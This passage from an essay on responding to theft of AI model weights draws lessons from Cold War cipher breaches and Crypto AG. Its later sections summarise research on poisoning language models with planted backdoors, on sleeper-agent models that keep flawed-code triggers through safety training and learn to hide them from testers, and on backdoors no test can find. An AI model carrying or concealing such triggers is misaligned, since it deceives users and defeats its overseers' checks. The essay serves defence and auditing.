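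A developer could comply with every rule in the table and still leave the people at risk uninformed, as the Cairo attaché was. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised summaries once a year. None of the rules requires a developer to tell its customers that someone has stolen its weights, though data protection laws and contracts may require this if the customers' data was exposed.

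### Promises in safety frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. California's law now requires large developers to describe in them how they protect unreleased weights and how they respond to critical safety incidents. A theft that injures no one isn't a critical safety incident, so a framework can meet the incident-response requirement without mentioning such a theft.

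The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued in 2025 concentrate on preventing theft and tie stronger security to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than its basic level of protection, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Both promises depend on what the model can do. None of the three frameworks set a deadline for telling customers or the public that the company's weights had been stolen.

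*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that industry frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear thresholds for an emergency response. The study concerns AI systems that escape human control, but a theft of model weights raises the same problem. If the staff on duty don't know what evidence justifies calling the government, they will probably wait for more evidence before they call.

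A better promise would set deadlines. For example, a developer could promise to tell the authorities within a day of reasonably suspecting a theft, warn customers within three days if the intruder could reach anything of theirs, and announce the theft within 30 days unless a government asks in writing for a delay. Each time it reports, the developer should also say which systems it has checked, so that it doesn't have to correct itself repeatedly as Fireworks did.

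### People and procedures after Walker

People who are told that a system failed need a reason to trust it again. After the FBI arrested John Walker in 1985 for selling the navy's keys, the US armed forces tried to provide one by changing who could handle keys and how.

Walker could photograph key lists because he was often alone with them. New rules for two-person control required at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handled the most sensitive keys, and both had to know the procedures well enough to spot a breach. The safes had two locks, and no one person could open both.

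The armed forces gradually replaced printed keys with electronic ones. A clerk loaded the keys into a cipher machine from a small device, or the machine received them over an encrypted link. Fewer people therefore saw the keys, which addressed the weakness Heath later found in the navy's audits, that they could not detect copying. Some paper keys remained in use for decades.

Walker had avoided a routine reinvestigation by forging the paperwork in his own file. The Defense Department ordered a 10% cut in the number of people with security clearances, reinvestigated more of those who kept them, and gave more lie detector tests.

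The best evidence for the first two reforms is that they removed the opportunity Walker had used. It is harder to show from results that they worked. No comparable sale of American naval keys appears to have come to light since. Suppose that, without the reforms, a new ring would have started once every 20 years on average. The chance of none starting in 40 years would be

e^(−40/20) ≈ 14%

If investigators discovered only half of such rings, the chance of seeing none would rise to e^(−1), or 37%. Forty years without a known case would therefore be fairly weak evidence that the reforms had worked, especially since Walker went unnoticed for about 17 years and the end of the Cold War reduced the demand for naval keys.

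The case of Aldrich Ames is direct evidence against relying on vetting. Ames, a CIA officer, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985, passed lie detector tests in 1986 and 1991, and was not arrested until 1994.

Two-person control also gives less protection than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 would steal a secret. If employees decide independently, the chance that both members of a pair would do it is one in 100 million. But Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son. If a willing thief could persuade one colleague in 50 to help, the chance for a given pair would be about

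2 × (1/10,000) × (1/50) = 1 in 250,000

which is 400 times as high. An AI developer that requires a second person to approve access to weights should therefore assign the approver at random, preferably from another team, instead of letting engineers choose a friend.

According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, the EU code already asks developers to run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, and to provide training in recognising insider threats. For model weights, the nearest equivalent to electronic key delivery is a key service that sends the decryption key straight to an approved machine, so that an engineer can run the model without being able to copy a readable version of it.

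### Helping an ally replace weak ciphers

A country with secure ciphers can still lose secrets through a partner's weak ones. In the early 1950s American and British cryptographers believed that some French government ciphers were weak enough for the Soviet Union to read. France belonged to NATO, so its diplomats' telegrams could reveal allied plans.

The British and American governments held a joint conference on the problem in 1951 and then raised it with the French. The conversation was awkward because the best proof that a cipher is weak is a decrypted message, and the British and Americans did not want to explain how closely they had been studying an ally's traffic. They faced the same difficulty with other NATO members. By the mid-1950s, NATO was circulating general guidance on dangerous cipher practices, which let each government find its own mistakes without being publicly accused.

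NATO also needed systems that all its members could share. It began with the combined British and American machine from the war and moved to the KL-7, an American rotor machine, in the 1950s. An agency in Washington judged whether ciphers were good enough for NATO secrets. Supplying a replacement along with criticism of a cipher made the advice much easier to follow. Headquarters in Paris had similarly distributed reserve systems when it withdrew the keys lost at Colmar.

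An AI developer depends on its partners in a similar way. A cloud company that hosts the weights, or a contractor with access to them, can undo the developer's precautions. After a theft, the developer could give every host the same list of required changes and help the smaller ones make them. It should accept inspection in return, because some partners will reasonably suspect that the breach began with the developer.

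Smaller NATO members had to trust the United States for much of their security. They relied largely on American experts to assess American machines, and could hardly have found a well-hidden deliberate weakness themselves.

### Crypto AG

Many governments outside the main alliances bought their cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland founded by Boris Hagelin. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. It kept selling machines, and over its lifetime it supplied more than 100 governments. Engineers weakened the machines for many of these customers so that American and German codebreakers could read their messages. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018.

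Customers had hints about the real owners. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He knew nothing about who really owned the company, but after his release he began asking questions in public. According to a CIA history that The Washington Post obtained, several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020.

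Iran had few good options, even if its decision looks foolish in hindsight. The weakened machines' output could pass ordinary statistical tests, because ciphertext can look random to anyone who doesn't know the flaw. Changing suppliers would have been expensive, and the new supplier might also have had a secret owner.

Doubt about the company also continued after its owners sold it. The Swedish businessman who bought its name and foreign business in 2018 said he had known nothing of its past. After that past became public, his firm could not get the export licences it needed and had to lay off most of its staff.

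One robust defence for customers who can't inspect a supplier is to encrypt a message with that company's system and then encrypt the result with another's, using separate keys. An eavesdropper who controls only one of the companies still can't read the message. After a theft of model weights, a bank or hospital could similarly check important answers with a second developer's model. This protects less well than double encryption, because both models may have learned the same errors or planted material from public data.

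### Whether the intruder changed the model

Customers of a breached developer need to know whether the model they are using is still the one the developer trained. An intruder who could read the weights may also have altered them, added material to the training data, or changed the code that trains or runs the model. At Cursor, an intruder started with a read-only key and ended up replacing a program that the company distributed to its users.

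A hash is the simplest way to check whether a model file has changed. A program reduces the whole file to a short number, commonly of 256 bits. The chance that an altered file would produce the same number by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a match for a good hash function. If today's hash matches the one recorded when the developer finished the model, the file is unchanged.

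The recorded hash has to be somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, because someone who can replace both the file and its hash leaves no mismatch to find. A matching hash also doesn't rule out a change made before the developer recorded the hash. The check covers only the stored file, so it can't detect an intruder who controls a running server and alters the copy of the model in memory, or the program that passes prompts to the model.

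Developers can extend the idea to training, during which they regularly save versions of the model called checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the system can compute

*h*ₙ = *H*(*w*ₙ, *d*ₙ, *c*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where *H* is the hash function, *w*ₙ the weights, *d*ₙ the data used since the last checkpoint, *c*ₙ the code, and *h*ₙ₋₁ the previous result. The developer signs each *h*ₙ with a private key. Since every result depends on the one before, nobody can quietly replace an early checkpoint without breaking the rest of the chain. But a signature shows only who signed the checkpoint. If the intruder had already corrupted the data, the system would have signed the corrupted model as readily as a clean one.

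### Rebuilding from a trusted version

If the developer can't exclude tampering, it can go back to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and repeat the later training. Suppose that a 90-day training run cost $200 million and that the intruder was present for the last 21 days. Repeating those days would cost about

(21/90) × $200 million ≈ $47 million

The estimate depends on knowing when the intruder arrived. Investigators often move that date earlier as they find more evidence, and each extra week adds nearly $16 million. A developer that can't establish the date may have to start over.

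Comparing the rebuilt model with the suspect one would be useful, but the two will seldom match exactly even if nobody tampered with either. Thousands of chips add up numbers in slightly different orders each time, which changes the rounding errors, and training magnifies the differences. The comparison can be precise only if the developer controlled the order of the calculations from the start.

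Retraining on the same data also reproduces any damage in it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger, by adding 250 documents to the training text. The same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger model had read over 20 times as much clean text. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents. But 250 documents are very hard to find by reading samples from trillions of tokens, so the developer needs an old, hashed copy of the data to compare with.

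### Tests for hidden behaviour

The remaining option is to examine the model itself. Testers can send it a great many prompts and look for bad answers, but a backdoor responds only to its trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a billion contains the trigger, then the chance of hitting it in ten million random prompts is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁷) ≈ 1%

Testers do better if they can guess what an intruder would want, such as a model that writes insecure code for a particular customer.

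In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some of the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests without being safer. A developer therefore can't clean a suspect model just by repeating its safety training.

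Looking inside the model is more promising. Anthropic researchers later found that they could predict very accurately when the same models would misbehave from a simple measurement of the models' internal activity. They warned that the result might depend on how they had built the backdoors, and an intruder who knew about the method could try to build a backdoor that evades it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can add a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's answers will find. For some simple kinds of network, even a person with the weights can't find it. A clean test result therefore can't guarantee a clean model, just as the statistical tests could not clear a Crypto AG machine. The proof does not show that every intruder could add such a backdoor to a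 large language model.

These checks are strongest in combination. A matching hash from an independent record made before the intrusion is far better evidence than any number of tests on the model's answers. Without such a record, the next best choice is to rebuild from an older checkpoint and verified data. In the meantime, those tests are mainly useful for finding clumsy tampering.

### What outside assessors can confirm

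When a developer says its model is still sound after a breach, customers have to trust the company that failed to protect it. Outside assessors can help. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

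How much a team can find depends heavily on its access to the model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all of them succeeded. The fourth could only prompt it, as a customer would, and failed. The exercise involved one model, and the teams knew to look for a hidden aim, so it probably overstates how well such teams would do after a real intrusion.

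After a theft, assessors with an employee's access could check whether the developer's public account matched its logs and whether it had told the authorities when it said it had. They could interview staff without a manager present and recompute the hashes themselves. If the developer had deposited its hashes with them before the theft, they could check whether anyone had changed the stored weights since then. Neither company's announcement was about investigating thefts. The assessing organisations know more about how models behave than about tracing an intruder through a network, so they would need forensic specialists for part of the work.

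Assessors could not rule out that a copy exists, because they can't search the thief's machines and they depend on logs that the developer kept and the intruder didn't erase. The agreed scope of their review may also exclude the system where the theft began. If a redaction removes a detail that customers need, the assessors should at least be free to say so. Their most useful statement would list the systems and dates they examined, those they did not, and any missing records.
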